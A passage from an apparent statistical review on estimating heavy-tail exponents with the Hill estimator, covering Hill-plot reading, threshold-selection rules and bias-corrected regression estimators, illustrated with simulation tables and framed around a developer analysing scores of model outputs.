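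A sample of 2,000 contains little information about A(t) beyond t of a few hundred. Suppose one tail has A(t) proportional to t^(−1/4) and another has A(t) proportional to 1/log t, which means ρ = 0. As k goes from 100 down to 10, n/k rises from 20 to 200. Over that range, A falls by 44% for the first tail and 43% for the second. The relative standard error of H(k) grows from 10% to 32%, so the sample has no realistic chance of distinguishing the two tails. Between t = 200 and t = 2,000,000, however, A falls by 90% for the first tail and only 63% for the second.

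Drees and colleagues say a large enough sample allows a rough graphical check, because the drift of H(k) should follow a power of k. But they add that in practice "one never knows" which second-order condition applies.

Weaker conditions help only partly. Lederer and colleagues compare the Hall–Welsh form, which fixes the leading departure exactly, with a von Mises condition, which only requires the local departure to stay below some constant times t^ρ. The von Mises condition covers more distributions, but the constant and ρ are still unknown. Assuming only regular variation, they also prove that, with a chosen probability, the error of H(k) is at most γ·V + B. V comes from the gamma distribution and can be calculated for any k. B, which represents the bias, goes to zero as k/n does, but its value for a given sample is unknown. They conjecture that, without further assumptions, no universal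 method can give even a lower bound on the k that balances the two terms.

In applications, the analyst therefore often assumes a value of ρ. Bladt and colleagues do this in one calculation for 837 motor insurance claims, setting ρ = −1. They infer from the plot that the tail looks like a Burr distribution, which implies β = 1, and get a best k of 112 and an estimate of 0.56. They call this a naive solution. With ρ = −1/4 and the same β, the formula would give a best k of 20. In their simulations with 100 and 500 observations, estimating ρ from the data was no better than fixing it at −1, because the extra noise cancelled any gain.

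## How should a Hill plot be read?

A Hill plot is a graph of H(k) against k, often for every k from 1 to n − 1. The usual advice is to look for a stretch where the curve is roughly level and take its height as the estimate, because moving the threshold within the power-law region should hardly change the estimate.

Some Hill plots are easy to read. *Heavy Tail Modeling and Teletraffic Data* (Resnick, 1997) plots 4,045 telephone call durations, and the curve levels off at a tail exponent between 0.9 and 1, which implies an infinite mean. But most plots are harder to read. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways to choose a threshold and calls reading a Hill plot "notoriously difficult".

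### Noise and bias in the curve

Under the second-order condition, Drees and colleagues prove that the middle part of a Hill plot is close to

H(k) ≈ γ + γ·W(k)/k + A(n/k)/(1 − ρ).

W is a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. W(k) has mean zero and standard deviation √k, so the second term is noise of size γ/√k. The last term is the bias. The approximation does not cover the first few values of k or values close to n.

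In the Hall–Welsh class, the bias term is proportional to k^(−ρ). For ρ = −1, the bias grows linearly from zero, so the curve drifts steadily away from γ. For ρ = −1/4, most of the bias appears at small k, and the curve then flattens. The closer ρ is to zero, the more the bias looks like a constant offset, which a reader cannot distinguish by eye from a correct estimate.

### Flat by chance

Because H(k) is a running mean of the scaled spacings, neighbouring points on the plot share nearly all their data. For Pareto data, the correlation between H(j) and H(k), with j below k, is √(j/k). This is 0.71 for j = 100 and k = 200, and 0.97 for j = 190 and k = 200. This correlation is enough to make the right side of a Hill plot look stable.

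The typical change between k = 100 and k = 200 is γ·√(1/100 − 1/200), or 7% of γ. The standard error at k = 100 is 10% of γ. So a curve can stay fairly level over this range while being 10% too high or too low.

A Hill plot can also look level because the random error shrinks as the bias grows. For 2,000 Fréchet scores, the bias is about k/8,000 as a fraction of γ. If H(100) has a random error of +10% and the noise in the later spacings averages out to zero, the random error falls to 10/k. The total error is then 7.5% at k = 200, 7.1% at k = 283 and 7.5% at k = 400, so the curve is level to within half a percentage point over this range but too high throughout.

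### The Hill horror plot

Some tails produce a misleading plot even without random error. The best-known example is the "Hill Horror Plot" in Resnick's paper. One panel uses 10,000 simulated values with a tail that behaves like (log x)^10/x, so α and γ are both 1, but the curve stays far from 1.

If the tail equals (log x)^10/x exactly, the mean log ratio above a threshold exceeds the true γ by 30% for the top 1% of observations, 28% for the top 0.1% and 22% for the top millionth. No practical k gives an estimate close to γ. As with the log-gamma tail, the bias changes so slowly that the plot can look stable.

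Grama and Spokoiny (2003), in *Pareto approximation of the tail by local exponential modeling*, draw 100 Hill plots for a milder case, with tail e·log(x)/x for x above e and again γ = 1. The mean log ratio above a threshold t is exactly 1 + 1/log t, so the bias is 20% for the top 10% of observations and 13% for the top 1%. They quote the warning in a 1997 textbook by Embrechts, Klüppelberg and Mikosch that the horror plot "would fool most, if not all", whatever method one uses to choose k.

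Their own view is more favourable to Hill. They argue that H(k) is a good estimate of a different quantity, the index of the Pareto distribution that best fits the data above the threshold. ("Best" means closest in Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.) This index equals the mean log ratio above the threshold, and in their simulations the Hill plots follow it well. This defence is fair if the aim is to describe scores not far above the threshold. It doesn't help a developer who wants the one-in-a-million score, because the best-fitting index keeps changing as the threshold rises towards that score.

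For such tails, Jordanova and Stehlík suggest holding k fixed and plotting the estimate as n grows. In their simulations, this was more informative than a Hill plot. It suits a developer who keeps collecting outputs, although the bias still falls very slowly when the tail has a logarithmic factor.

### A false plateau

Stable distributions are the possible limits of suitably scaled sums of independent variables. When their exponent α is below 2, their tails eventually follow a power law with that exponent, but for α near 2 this happens only very far out. Closer in, the tail probability falls faster, as if the exponent were larger.

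In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron simulated 10,000 values from a symmetric stable distribution with α = 1.8. The Hill plot has a plateau between k = 200 and k = 400, at an exponent of about 2.85. The estimates are close to 1.8 only for k below 50, which is the top 0.5% of the sample. For α = 1.95, no k gives the right exponent.

The plateau puts γ at 0.35, but the true value is 0.56. The estimate looks precise because its standard error at k = 300 is about 0.02. It also implies a finite variance when the true variance is infinite, and it makes the tail look too light. When the level rises tenfold, the tail probability shrinks by a factor about eleven times larger under the plateau's exponent of 2.85 than under the true exponent of 1.8.

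More data did not remove the plateau. Weron plotted k up to 10% of the sample and found flat stretches at nearly the same heights with a million values and with 100 million. The correct value appeared only when Weron enlarged the far left of the plot, where k was below about 0.05% of the sample. These are single simulated samples, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the plateau persisted across sample sizes.

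*Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) gives a less extreme example from real data, the sizes of 2,785 files. The Hill plot levels off between k = 470 and k = 680, at a γ of about 1.30. A bias-corrected estimator levels off at about 1.10, and a line with the corresponding slope fits the largest 278 files better than one based on the Hill estimate. The Hill plateau uses the largest 17% to 24% of the files, so much of its data comes from files smaller than the 278 used to check the fit.

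Comparing the plot with an estimator that does not assume a power law can also expose a problem. Belzile and Davison do this with 3,311 daily summer rainfall totals from Padova. The Hill plot seems stable up to about k = 150, but generalized Pareto fits to the same data give much lower shape estimates.

### A logarithmic axis

On an ordinary axis, the small values of k are crowded together at the left edge. Cătălin Stărică suggested plotting H(k) against log k instead. The horizontal coordinate of this plot, called an altHill plot, is θ = log k/log n, which runs from 0 to 1. For n = 2,000, the estimates up to k = 30 take up 45% of the width of an altHill plot, compared with 1.5% of an ordinary Hill plot.

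The correlation √(j/k) between the Hill estimates at j and k depends only on the ratio j/k, so equal distances on a logarithmic axis correspond to equal correlations. Using this axis removes the misleading appearance of stability on the right side of the plot. Belzile and Davison also recommend a logarithmic axis.

Drees and colleagues compare the two displays by their occupation time, the share of the horizontal axis over which the curve lies close to γ. "Close" means within ε/√k* of γ, where ε is a constant and k* is the k at which bias and noise are of similar size, so that √k*·|A(n/k*)| is about 1. The best achievable error is also of order 1/√k*. They consider only k up to a limit l, such as n/log n, because the second-order condition describes only the upper tail.

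For ρ below zero, the occupation time is of order k*/l on the ordinary axis and 1/log l on the logarithmic one. The orders differ because the accurate estimates have k within some constant factor of k*, and the width of this range is proportional to k* on the ordinary axis but doesn't depend on k* on the logarithmic axis. As n grows, k*/l shrinks much faster than 1/log l, so the altHill plot has the larger occupation time when n is large. The same holds for ρ = 0 if ε is below 1 and |A| eventually decreases.

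The theorem concerns large samples and leaves out constants, so its relevance to 2,000 scores depends on the tail. For a Fréchet distribution with γ = 1, k* is about 250 and n/log n is about 260. Accurate estimates already fill much of an ordinary plot, so a logarithmic axis adds little. For a Burr distribution with γ = 1 and ρ = −1/4, k* is about 13. The share of the plot that accurate estimates fill is then of order 5% on the ordinary axis and 18% on the logarithmic one.

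The result reverses for exact Pareto data, because the Hill estimator then has no bias and is most accurate at the far right of the plot, where k is comparable to n. Drees and colleagues show that, as n grows, the share of the ordinary plot's width where the estimate is within a distance of order 1/√n of γ tends to a positive limit, while the altHill plot's share tends to zero. For n = 2,000, the range of k from 200 to 2,000 takes up 90% of the ordinary plot's width but only 30% on the altHill plot's logarithmic axis. Because the better display depends on the tail, they recommend drawing both plots.

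The choice of axis can change a conclusion. Resnick analyses 783 gaps between packets arriving at a network server. The ordinary plot suggests an exponent of about 0.8, which implies an infinite mean, but this value occurs near k = 400, about half the sample. A smoothed altHill plot makes 1.1 more plausible, which implies a finite mean. He adds that 783 observations seem too few for much confidence in either estimate.

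### Smoothing, and plotting α instead of γ

Resnick and Stărică (1997), in *Smoothing the Hill Estimator*, reduce the roughness of the plot by averaging neighbouring estimates. The smoothed value at k is the mean of H(k + 1), H(k + 2), ..., H(uk), where u is usually 2 or 3. Averaging the Brownian term over this window gives a variance of

(γ²/k) · 2(u − 1 − log u)/(u − 1)².

For u = 2 this is 61% of the variance of H(k). (Resnick prints (2/u)(1 − log u/u) for the reduction factor, which agrees with this one only for large u and gives 65% here.)

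The gain from smoothing is smaller than it looks, because the smoothed value at k uses scores down to rank 2k + 1. The plain estimate H(2k) uses the same scores and has half the variance of H(k). Smoothing makes the curve easier to read and less sensitive to the exact k, but it does not get more precision from the same data. It also does not remove bias, and for ρ = −1 and u = 2 the smoothed value has about 1.5 times the bias of H(k).

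Resnick plots 1/H(k), an estimate of α, while Drees and colleagues plot H(k) itself. Both plots are level in the same places, but one rises where the other falls, and the noise looks different on each scale. With γ = 1 and k = 5, one standard error either side of the true value runs from 0.55 to 1.45 on the γ scale, which becomes 0.69 to 1.81 on the α scale, so a plot of α exaggerates the errors that make a tail look light.

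### How accurate is reading off a plateau?

To test the visual advice, Drees and colleagues turned it into a formula. Their estimator picks the value whose surrounding band of 1.5 estimated standard errors contains the altHill curve over the largest share of the axis. They drew 1,000 samples for each distribution and sample size, and divided the estimator's root mean squared error by that of the best possible Hill estimate, which uses the fixed k that minimises this error in the simulations.

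| Distribution | γ | Error relative to best Hill, n = 100 | Error relative to best Hill, n = 200 | Error as a share of γ, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | 1 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 21% |
| Fréchet | 1 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 18% |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.26 | 72% |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.52 | 220% |
| Log-gamma | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 30% |
| Pareto | 1 | 2.37 | 2.41 | 17% |

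For the Cauchy, Fréchet and log-gamma samples, reading the estimate off a plateau gives only a slightly larger error than using the best k. For the Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, the error is about 50% larger. The bigger problem there is that even the best possible Hill estimate has an error of about 145% of γ at n = 200, so no way of reading the plot could have given a useful answer.

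On Pareto data the estimator has more than twice the error of the best Hill estimate, and the ratio grows to 3.14 at n = 1,000. This happens because the estimator, like the logarithmic axis, gives too little weight to large k, where Pareto data are most informative. A wider band would help when ρ is far below zero and a narrower one when it is close to zero, but choosing the right width requires some knowledge of ρ.

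### A plot that stops at k = 30

If a developer has 2,000 scores and trusts only the top 1.5%, the Hill plot ends at k = 30. Belzile and Davison suggest a minimum of about 20 observations above the threshold, which leaves eleven points. For Pareto data, the estimates at any two of these points have a correlation of at least 0.82, and the estimate typically changes by only 13% of γ from k = 20 to k = 30. The curve will often look flat there, so flatness is very weak evidence of a power law.

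Such a plot also cannot reveal a moderate bias. For the Burr distribution with ρ = −1/4, the average estimate is 27% above γ at k = 10 and 40% above it at k = 30. For Pareto data, the estimate typically changes at random by 26% of γ between those two values of k, about twice this drift of 13 percentage points.

A large departure from a power law is easier to see. For Pareto data, H(30) is at least twice H(10) in only about 1.5% of samples, so a curve that doubles between k = 10 and k = 30 is a reason to doubt the power law. A sudden upward jump at k means there is a large gap between X(k) and X(k+1), and the developer can read the outputs on either side of the gap to see whether they are different kinds of failure.

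The other displays add little at this sample size. Smoothing with u = 2 leaves no points beyond k = 15, and on a logarithmic axis almost half the width is taken up by k from 1 to 5, where the standard error is at least 45% of γ.

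## How many of the largest observations should be used?

Many published rules calculate k from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to judge a plot by eye. Most are designed to find the k that minimises the mean squared error of H(k). That error depends on γ, which is unknown, and on A, which is very hard to estimate from a sample, so each rule minimises a substitute for it.

### Plugging in estimates of ρ and β

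The most direct rule is to estimate ρ and β and insert them into the formula for the best k. The result is very sensitive to ρ. With n = 2,000 and β = 1, the best k falls from 200 when ρ = −1 to 27 when ρ = −1/4.

Drees (2018), in *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks*, fits a Pareto model with an explicit second-order term and chooses k, the number of largest observations used, to minimise the mean squared error implied by the fit. On two simulated samples of 1,000 values, one Fréchet and one with a logarithmic factor, the resulting k was too large and the bias was considerable. Two samples are weak evidence, but Belzile and Davison reach a similar view in their review, where they find second-order functions so difficult to estimate that using them in data analysis seems impossible.

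### The double bootstrap

A bootstrap imitates repeated sampling by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data. Peter Hall showed in 1990 that the ordinary bootstrap fails for choosing k because it doesn't reproduce the bias of H(k). In 2001 Danielsson, de Haan, Peng and de Vries avoided the problem by drawing smaller samples and using a statistic whose limiting value is known.

The statistic is M(k) − 2H(k)², where M(k) is the average squared log ratio of the top k scores. For an exponential variable, the mean square is twice the square of the mean, so under a power law this difference is close to zero whatever γ is. For large n, the k that minimises its mean square is a constant multiple of the best k for the Hill estimator. The method has three steps:

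1. Draw many bootstrap samples of size n₁, smaller than n, and find the k₁ that minimises the average of (M − 2H²)².
2. Do the same with samples of size n₂ = n₁²/n to get k₂.
3. Calculate k₁²/k₂ and multiply it by a correction factor that depends on log k₁/log n₁.

The third step works because the best k is proportional to a power of the sample size, say c·n^a. Then k₁²/k₂ is about c·(n₁²/n₂)^a, which equals c·n^a because n₁²/n₂ = n. The correction factor converts this best k for the auxiliary statistic into the best k for H(k).

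Drees says the result depends crucially on the hidden setting, n₁. With n = 2,000 and n₁ = 600, the second-stage samples contain only 180 observations. Drees suggests searching from log n₁ to n₁/log n₁ in the first stage. Applying the same formula to the second stage would give a range from k = 5 to k = 35.

The double bootstrap gave reasonable values of k on Drees's two samples of 1,000. It did worse in a larger study, *Tail Index Estimation* (2019), in which Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 10,000 values from each of several distributions. For a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, the estimated exponent averaged 2.52, but the true value is 4. They explain that the criterion the method minimizes is often flat and volatile near the optimum, so it has no clear minimum.

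### Comparing estimates at different k

Drees and Kaufmann proposed a sequential rule in 1998. If H(k) differs from an earlier H(i) by more than noise would produce, H(k) is probably biased. The noise in H(i) is of order γ/√i, so the rule stops at the first k for which √i·|H(i) − H(k)| exceeds a threshold r for some i below k.

They recommend r = 2.5·n^(1/4) times a pilot estimate of γ, which uses the top 2√n scores. For n = 2,000 this is about 17 times the pilot estimate, so the first stop overshoots the best k. The rule therefore finds a second stopping point with the lower threshold r^0.7 and calculates

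( k(r^0.7) / k(r)^0.7 )^(1/0.3),

times a constant that depends on γ and ρ. Under the second-order condition, k(r) is proportional to the best k times a fixed power of r, and r cancels from this expression. The price is the exponent 1/0.3, which turns a 10% error in k(r^0.7) into a 37% error in the answer.

Boucheron and Thomas (2015), in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity*, keep the first stage, lower the threshold and drop the correction. Their rule increases k from 30 and chooses the last value before H(k) differs from some earlier H(i) by more than √(2.1·log log n)·H(i)/√i. For n = 2,000, √(2.1·log log n) is 2.06, so k increases as long as H(k) is within about two standard errors of each earlier estimate, where the standard error is that of the earlier estimate.

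They also prove that, with a chosen probability, the estimate's error shrinks at the best rate any estimator can achieve without knowing ρ. The proof assumes only that the bias is at most a constant times (n/k)^ρ, and the rule doesn't require the value of ρ. Carpentier and Kim had shown that not knowing ρ increases the error by a factor of order (log log n)^(|ρ|/(1 + 2|ρ|)) in the worst case. For ρ = −1 and n = 2,000, that factor is only 1.27.

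The guarantee is of no use with 2,000 scores. Its proof starts the search above 60·log n, which is 456, and uses a much larger multiplier. Even if the guarantee only has to hold with probability 60%, the multiplier is about 26, and the error bound at k = 500 is more than 2γ. Boucheron and Thomas themselves call such bounds conservative.

Their simulations start at n = 10,000. The last two columns of the table show each rule's error divided by the error at the best k.

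| Distribution | Best k | Error at best k, as a share of γ | Boucheron–Thomas k, relative to best | Boucheron–Thomas error | Drees–Kaufmann error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet, γ = 0.5 | 1,145 | 3.6% | 2.9 | 2.12 | 1.03 |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 77 | 16% | 5.6 | 1.85 | 1.10 |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 15 | 53% | 13.9 | 1.76 | 1.10 |
| Log-gamma | 213 | 16% | 10.5 | 1.45 | 1.23 |
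| Two Pareto pieces, γ = 1 then 1.5 | 943 | 3.3% | 1.3 | 2.50 | 4.25 |

The simple rule uses too many observations and roughly doubles the error. The Drees–Kaufmann rule is close to optimal for the smooth distributions, but it does badly when the exponent changes abruptly, as it does here at the top fifteenth of the distribution.

Danielsson and colleagues found a much larger error for the Drees–Kaufmann rule. With the same Student t distribution (4 degrees of freedom) and the same n, their average estimated exponent was 2.64, which corresponds to a γ about 50% too high, whereas the table implies a typical error of about 18%. Boucheron and Thomas fixed ρ at −1 and used a different threshold and pilot estimate, so the settings probably explain much of the gap. It is therefore hard to judge a rule's accuracy without knowing its settings.

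### Matching the fitted power law to the data

In 2009, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman proposed a rule with no settings for the user to adjust. For each k, it fits a power law to the k largest observations with the Hill estimator and calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed tail probabilities. It then selects the k with the smallest distance. The rule is widely used in network science.

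The minimum distance procedure chooses k to give the closest fit, which doesn't necessarily give the most accurate estimate of γ. Drees, Janßen and colleagues show this in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) using exact Pareto data, for which the best choice is to use every observation. The distance between the data and the fitted distribution is typically of order 1/√k, which favours a large k, but a smaller k sometimes fits better by chance. In large samples, the procedure discards more than a quarter of the data about 25% of the time and more than half about 8% of the time. Its root mean squared error is 33% higher than with all the data for n = 100, and 36% higher for n = 1,000.

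Danielsson and colleagues measure the gap in the units of the scores instead. Under the fitted power law, about j of the n scores should exceed X(k+1)·(k/j)^H(k). For each k, their rule compares this level with the corresponding observed score for j = 1 to T and finds the largest absolute difference. It then selects the k for which that difference is smallest.

The largest few scores usually determine the result. For the scores 40, 22, 15, 11, 9 and 8 with k = 5, the formula gives 26.2 as the level that one score should exceed. The observed counterpart, X(2), is 22, so the gap is 4.2, and no other gap is larger than 0.8. Hoga (2019), in *Where does the tail begin?*, objects that the largest scores are very noisy, which can make the selected k volatile.

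The method also depends on a less obvious setting, T. For most of the Student t distributions simulated, the average k levelled off once T was large enough, but it did not for the one with 2 degrees of freedom. In an earlier version of *Tail Index Estimation*, Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues (2016) write that they had not managed to prove that the resulting estimate is consistent.

The next table gives average estimates of the exponent from the 2019 study, again with n = 10,000. The "plateau" rule selects the first stretch of the Hill plot where the estimated exponent stays within 0.3 of its starting value.

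| Distribution | True α | Best k in theory | Quantile distance | Plateau | Top 5% | Drees–Kaufmann | Double bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student t, 2 degrees of freedom | 2 | 1.92 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 1.85 | 1.70 | 1.71 |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 4 | 3.58 | 3.53 | 3.48 | 2.87 | 2.64 | 2.52 |
| Student t, 6 degrees of freedom | 6 | 4.96 | 4.49 | 4.29 | 3.38 | 3.14 | 2.92 |
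| Symmetric stable | 1.9 | 2.55 | 2.31 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 3.13 | 2.90 |
| Fréchet | 4 | 4.05 | 3.79 | 3.99 | 3.96 | 3.85 | 3.87 |

The quantile-distance rule has the smallest bias of the practical rules in four of the five rows. But averages don't measure how much the estimates vary from sample to sample, and a rule that tends to pick a small k will give noisy estimates. The study also has no results for samples as small as 2,000.

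### Trimmed Hill statistics

Bladt and colleagues keep the threshold X(k+1) fixed and leave out the smaller scores above it. Their trimmed statistic uses only the top b of the k scores:

T(b, k) = (average log ratio of the top b scores to X(k+1)) / (1 + 1/(b+1) + 1/(b+2) + ... + 1/k).

The denominator corrects for the top b log ratios being larger than average. T(k, k) is the Hill estimate, and for Pareto data every T(b, k) has mean γ. With the six scores above and k = 5, the values for b = 1 to 5 are 0.70, 0.73, 0.75, 0.74 and 0.74.

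If the power law holds above the threshold, T(b, k) should stay roughly level as b changes. Bladt and colleagues therefore calculate the variance of T(1, k), ..., T(k, k) for each k and find the k with the smallest variance. On average, this variance is about

0.503·γ²/k + f(ρ)·A(n/k)²,

where f is a known function. The mean squared error of H(k) has the same form with different constants, so the two minimising values of k differ by a factor that depends only on ρ. With ρ = −1, the last step is to divide by 2.62. The method needs no estimate of γ or β.

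Besides ρ, the method has a less obvious setting, the value of k where its search begins. This is n/5, which avoids the erratic variances at small k. Dividing by 2.62 then gives a final k of at least about n/13. For n = 2,000 the minimum is 152, far above the best k for the Burr distribution with ρ = −1/4.

The starting point of the search also affects the choice of k for their 837 insurance claims. Searching from 167 gives a minimum at 222 and a final k of 85. Searching from 4 gives a minimum at 38 and a final k of about 14. The second result is closer to about 20, where experts had suggested the tail changes.

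The simulations use samples of 100 and 500, much smaller than those in most of the other studies. The method compared well with an established rule by Guillou and Hall, and setting ρ to −1 did little harm except for the Student t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. Averaging T(b, k) over b also gives a new estimator of γ that puts more weight on the largest scores. This estimator had a lower mean squared error than H(k) for nearly every k.

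### Fixed fractions

Many analysts simply use the top 5% or 10% of observations. Zhou's language-model pilot and a 2014 study of stock returns by Kelly and Jiang both used the top 5%. This rule doesn't optimise any criterion, but the percentage is its only setting, and readers can see what was chosen.

With a fixed proportion, the threshold stays at the same quantile however large the sample becomes, so the bias never disappears. When the top 5% is used, the bias is about 1% of γ for a Fréchet distribution but 63% for the Burr distribution with ρ = −1/4. Belzile and Davison call fixed proportions inappropriate for this reason. The choice can also change a practical conclusion. When Danielsson and colleagues repeated Kelly and Jiang's analysis with the quantile-distance rule instead of the top 5%, the estimated reward for bearing tail risk fell from 4% to 2%.

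This theoretical objection matters less for a single sample. The top 5% of 2,000 scores is k = 100, which is too few for Fréchet data and too many for the Burr distribution, but the analyst can choose k before seeing the scores.

### The best k for a distant quantile

A developer usually wants a level that scores rarely exceed, and γ is only a step towards it. For a tail probability p, the estimate is X(k+1)·d^H(k), where d = k/(np) measures how far the target lies beyond the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, its variance is about γ²·(1 + (log d)²)/k, and its bias is about

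A(n/k)·( log d/(1 − ρ) − (1 − d^ρ)/(−ρ) ).

The first term in the brackets is the bias of H(k) multiplied by log d. The second appears because the true quantile also departs from a pure power law in the same direction, which cancels part of the bias. Estimating a quantile can therefore allow a larger k than estimating γ. The cancellation matters less as the target quantile moves further into the tail.

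For the Burr distribution with ρ = −1/4 and n = 2,000, these formulas give a best k of about 60 for the one-in-2,000 score, 47 for the one-in-20,000 score and 37 for the one-in-two-million score, compared with 27 for γ. These values are rough because the formulas keep only the leading terms.

In simulations, the best rule also depends on which part of the tail is being estimated. In Danielsson and colleagues' study of Student t distributions, the quantile-distance and plateau rules gave smaller errors in the top 1%, while using the largest 5% of observations, the double bootstrap and the Drees–Kaufmann rule did better closer to the centre. Drees concludes that a data set has no single optimal k, because the choice depends on the estimator and on the purpose.

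Hoga chooses k directly for estimating high quantiles. For each candidate k, the method estimates many high quantiles and scores the estimates against the data, using a penalty function that is smallest on average at the true quantile. It then selects the k with the lowest total penalty.

### The cost of searching

The standard error γ/√k assumes that k was fixed before anyone looked at the data. An analyst who tries many values of k and then reports this standard error for the chosen one ignores the randomness of the choice.

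Drees and colleagues measured the effect for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule on exact Pareto data. At both n = 100 and n = 1,000, nominal 95% intervals missed the true exponent more than 8% of the time, and nominal 99% intervals more than 2%. Exact Pareto data introduce no bias, so the search alone caused the extra misses.

The intervals can be corrected for this rule when the data are exactly Pareto. After the search, the estimate is no longer normally distributed, even in large samples, so intervals based on 1/√n need multipliers of 2.74 and 4.09 instead of the normal 1.96 and 2.58. With these multipliers, the miss rates were 4.8% and 1%. Hoga knew of no other limit theory for a k chosen from the data.

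Different rules for choosing the number of observations also produce different estimates. Danielsson and colleagues estimated tail exponents for 17,918 US stocks and found that the average absolute difference between two rules ranged from 0.39 to 1.44. They note that such differences lie outside the Hill estimator's confidence interval.

### When only the top 30 to 50 scores remain

Suppose a developer scored 2,000 outputs but kept only the 50 largest scores. Most of the rules then fail:

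- **Double bootstrap.** A bootstrap sample of 180 would contain only four or five of the retained scores on average.
- **Drees–Kaufmann.** The pilot estimate needs about 90 scores. Even with a pilot estimate from elsewhere, the rule would stop only if two Hill estimates differed by more than twice γ.
- **Boucheron–Thomas.** The search could cover only k = 30 to 49. For Pareto data, H(30) and H(49) typically differ by 11% of γ, and the rule allows 38%, so it would nearly always return the largest available k.
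- **Trimmed Hill selection.** The search should start at k = 400.

The two distance rules still run, but they would mostly be choosing between random fluctuations.

It is better to fix k before looking at the scores, say at 30, and to report H(30) with its standard error. The developer can add H(20) and H(49) to show how much the answer depends on k. For Pareto data these two typically differ by 17% of γ through chance alone, so a spread of that size is not evidence against a power law. The range between them is not a confidence interval. With only 30 scores, k can be at most 29.

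The developer can still use the trimmed statistics as a check at the chosen k. For Pareto data, the distribution of the ratios T(b + 1, k)/T(b, k) doesn't depend on γ, so the developer can simulate the range they should fall in. Bladt and colleagues warn that repeating this test at many values of k to find one that passes raises the rate of false alarms above the stated level.

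## Can the bias be estimated and removed?

When the power law is only approximate, the means of the scaled spacings move further from γ as the spacings get closer to the threshold, which biases the Hill estimator. Two papers published in 1999 proposed fitting this trend and estimating γ by the trend's value at the largest observation, where the bias vanishes.

### A trend in the scaled spacings

One of them, by Beirlant, Dierckx, Goegebeur and colleagues (1999), *Tail Index Estimation and an Exponential Regression Model*, was aimed at tails whose bias disappears very slowly. Beirlant and Goegebeur (2004), in *Simultaneous Tail Index Estimation*, write the model as

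i·log( X(i)/X(i+1) ) ≈ ( γ + b·(i/(k+1))^(−ρ) )·E(i), for i = 1 to k.

The E(i) are independent exponential variables with mean 1, and b is approximately A(n/k). Since −ρ is positive, the factor multiplying b rises from near 0 at the maximum to near 1 at the threshold. The rise is linear when ρ = −1. When ρ = −1/4, the factor reaches one half at i = k/16, so most of the trend lies among the largest scores.

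Leaving out b gives the Hill estimator, whose bias is b/(1 − ρ). Fitting γ and b together and keeping only γ removes this bias. The method fails at ρ = 0, where the factor equals 1 for every i and the data determine only the sum γ + b.

The trend is hard to detect because each spacing has a standard deviation as large as its mean. With ρ known, the standard error of the fitted b is about γ·(1 − ρ)·√(1 − 2ρ)/(|ρ|·√k). For 2,000 Fréchet scores and k = 317, the best k for the Hill estimator, b is 8% of γ and its standard error is 19% of γ. At the best k, b is less than half its standard error for every ρ below zero. A developer who finds no significant trend therefore can't conclude that the bias is negligible.

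### Likelihood and least squares

Feuerverger and Hall (1999), in *Estimating a Tail Exponent by Modelling Departure from a Pareto Distribution*, use a slightly different trend, γ·exp( D·(i/n)^(−ρ) ), which is always positive. For given values of D and ρ, the maximum-likelihood estimate of γ is

(1/k) · Σ i·log( X(i)/X(i+1) ) · exp( −D·(i/n)^(−ρ) ), summed over i = 1 to k.

This is the Hill estimator with each spacing divided by its trend. The estimates of D and ρ have no closed formula, so a computer has to search for the values that maximise the likelihood.

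Their second method takes the logarithm of each scaled spacing. The trend then becomes a sum,

log γ − 0.577 + D·(i/n)^(−ρ) + noise,

where −0.577 is the mean of the logarithm of a standard exponential variable. For a fixed ρ, this is an ordinary least-squares regression. The noise has variance π²/6, or about 1.64, so least squares has 64% more variance than maximum likelihood when the model holds. Feuerverger and Hall nevertheless consider it simpler and more robust, and the two methods performed similarly in their simulations.

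Those simulations used 100 samples of 20,000 values for each setting, with k = 250. At that k, the typical error of the Hill estimator was 1.3 to 3.6 times that of the full likelihood fit. When the Hill estimator used its own best k, the errors were about equal. Since nobody knows the best k in practice, the regression's main advantage is that its result depends less on k.

But the likelihood is nearly flat in ρ, so fixing ρ often helps. In one setting where the true exponent was 1, fixing ρ at its true value of −1 reduced the typical error from 0.30 to 0.23.

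An example in the same paper shows how much can depend on ρ. Feuerverger and Hall took the populations of Australian towns in 1921 and studied how far each fell short of a large reference town, treating the small differences as a power law near zero. As they went from the largest 100 towns to all 256, the Hill estimate of the exponent roughly doubled, and over all their choices it ranged from 1.57 to 3.53. The likelihood estimates stayed between 0.96 and 1.22 when they tied ρ to the exponent, but the estimate fell to 0.54 when they left ρ free. In simulations of similar data, the free fit gave about half the true exponent, so they preferred a value near 1.

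### The cost in variance

Fitting γ and b to the same k spacings, with ρ known, multiplies the variance of the γ estimate by ((1 − ρ)/ρ)². This factor comes from ordinary regression on w = (i/k)^(−ρ), where γ is the intercept. The variance of the fitted intercept is γ²/k times the ratio of the mean of w² to the variance of w. The mean of w² is 1/(1 − 2ρ) and the variance of w is ρ²/((1 − 2ρ)(1 − ρ)²), so the ratio is ((1 − ρ)/ρ)².

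The standard error therefore doubles at ρ = −1 and triples at ρ = −1/2. If ρ is also fitted from the same spacings, the variance factor becomes ((1 − ρ)/ρ)⁴, according to *Reduced-bias tail index estimators under a third order framework* (Caeiro, Gomes and Henriques Rodrigues, 2008). The table gives the standard errors for k = 100, as percentages of γ.

| ρ | Hill estimator | γ and b fitted, ρ known | γ, b and ρ fitted |
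|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| −1/2 | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| −1/4 | 10% | 50% | 250% |

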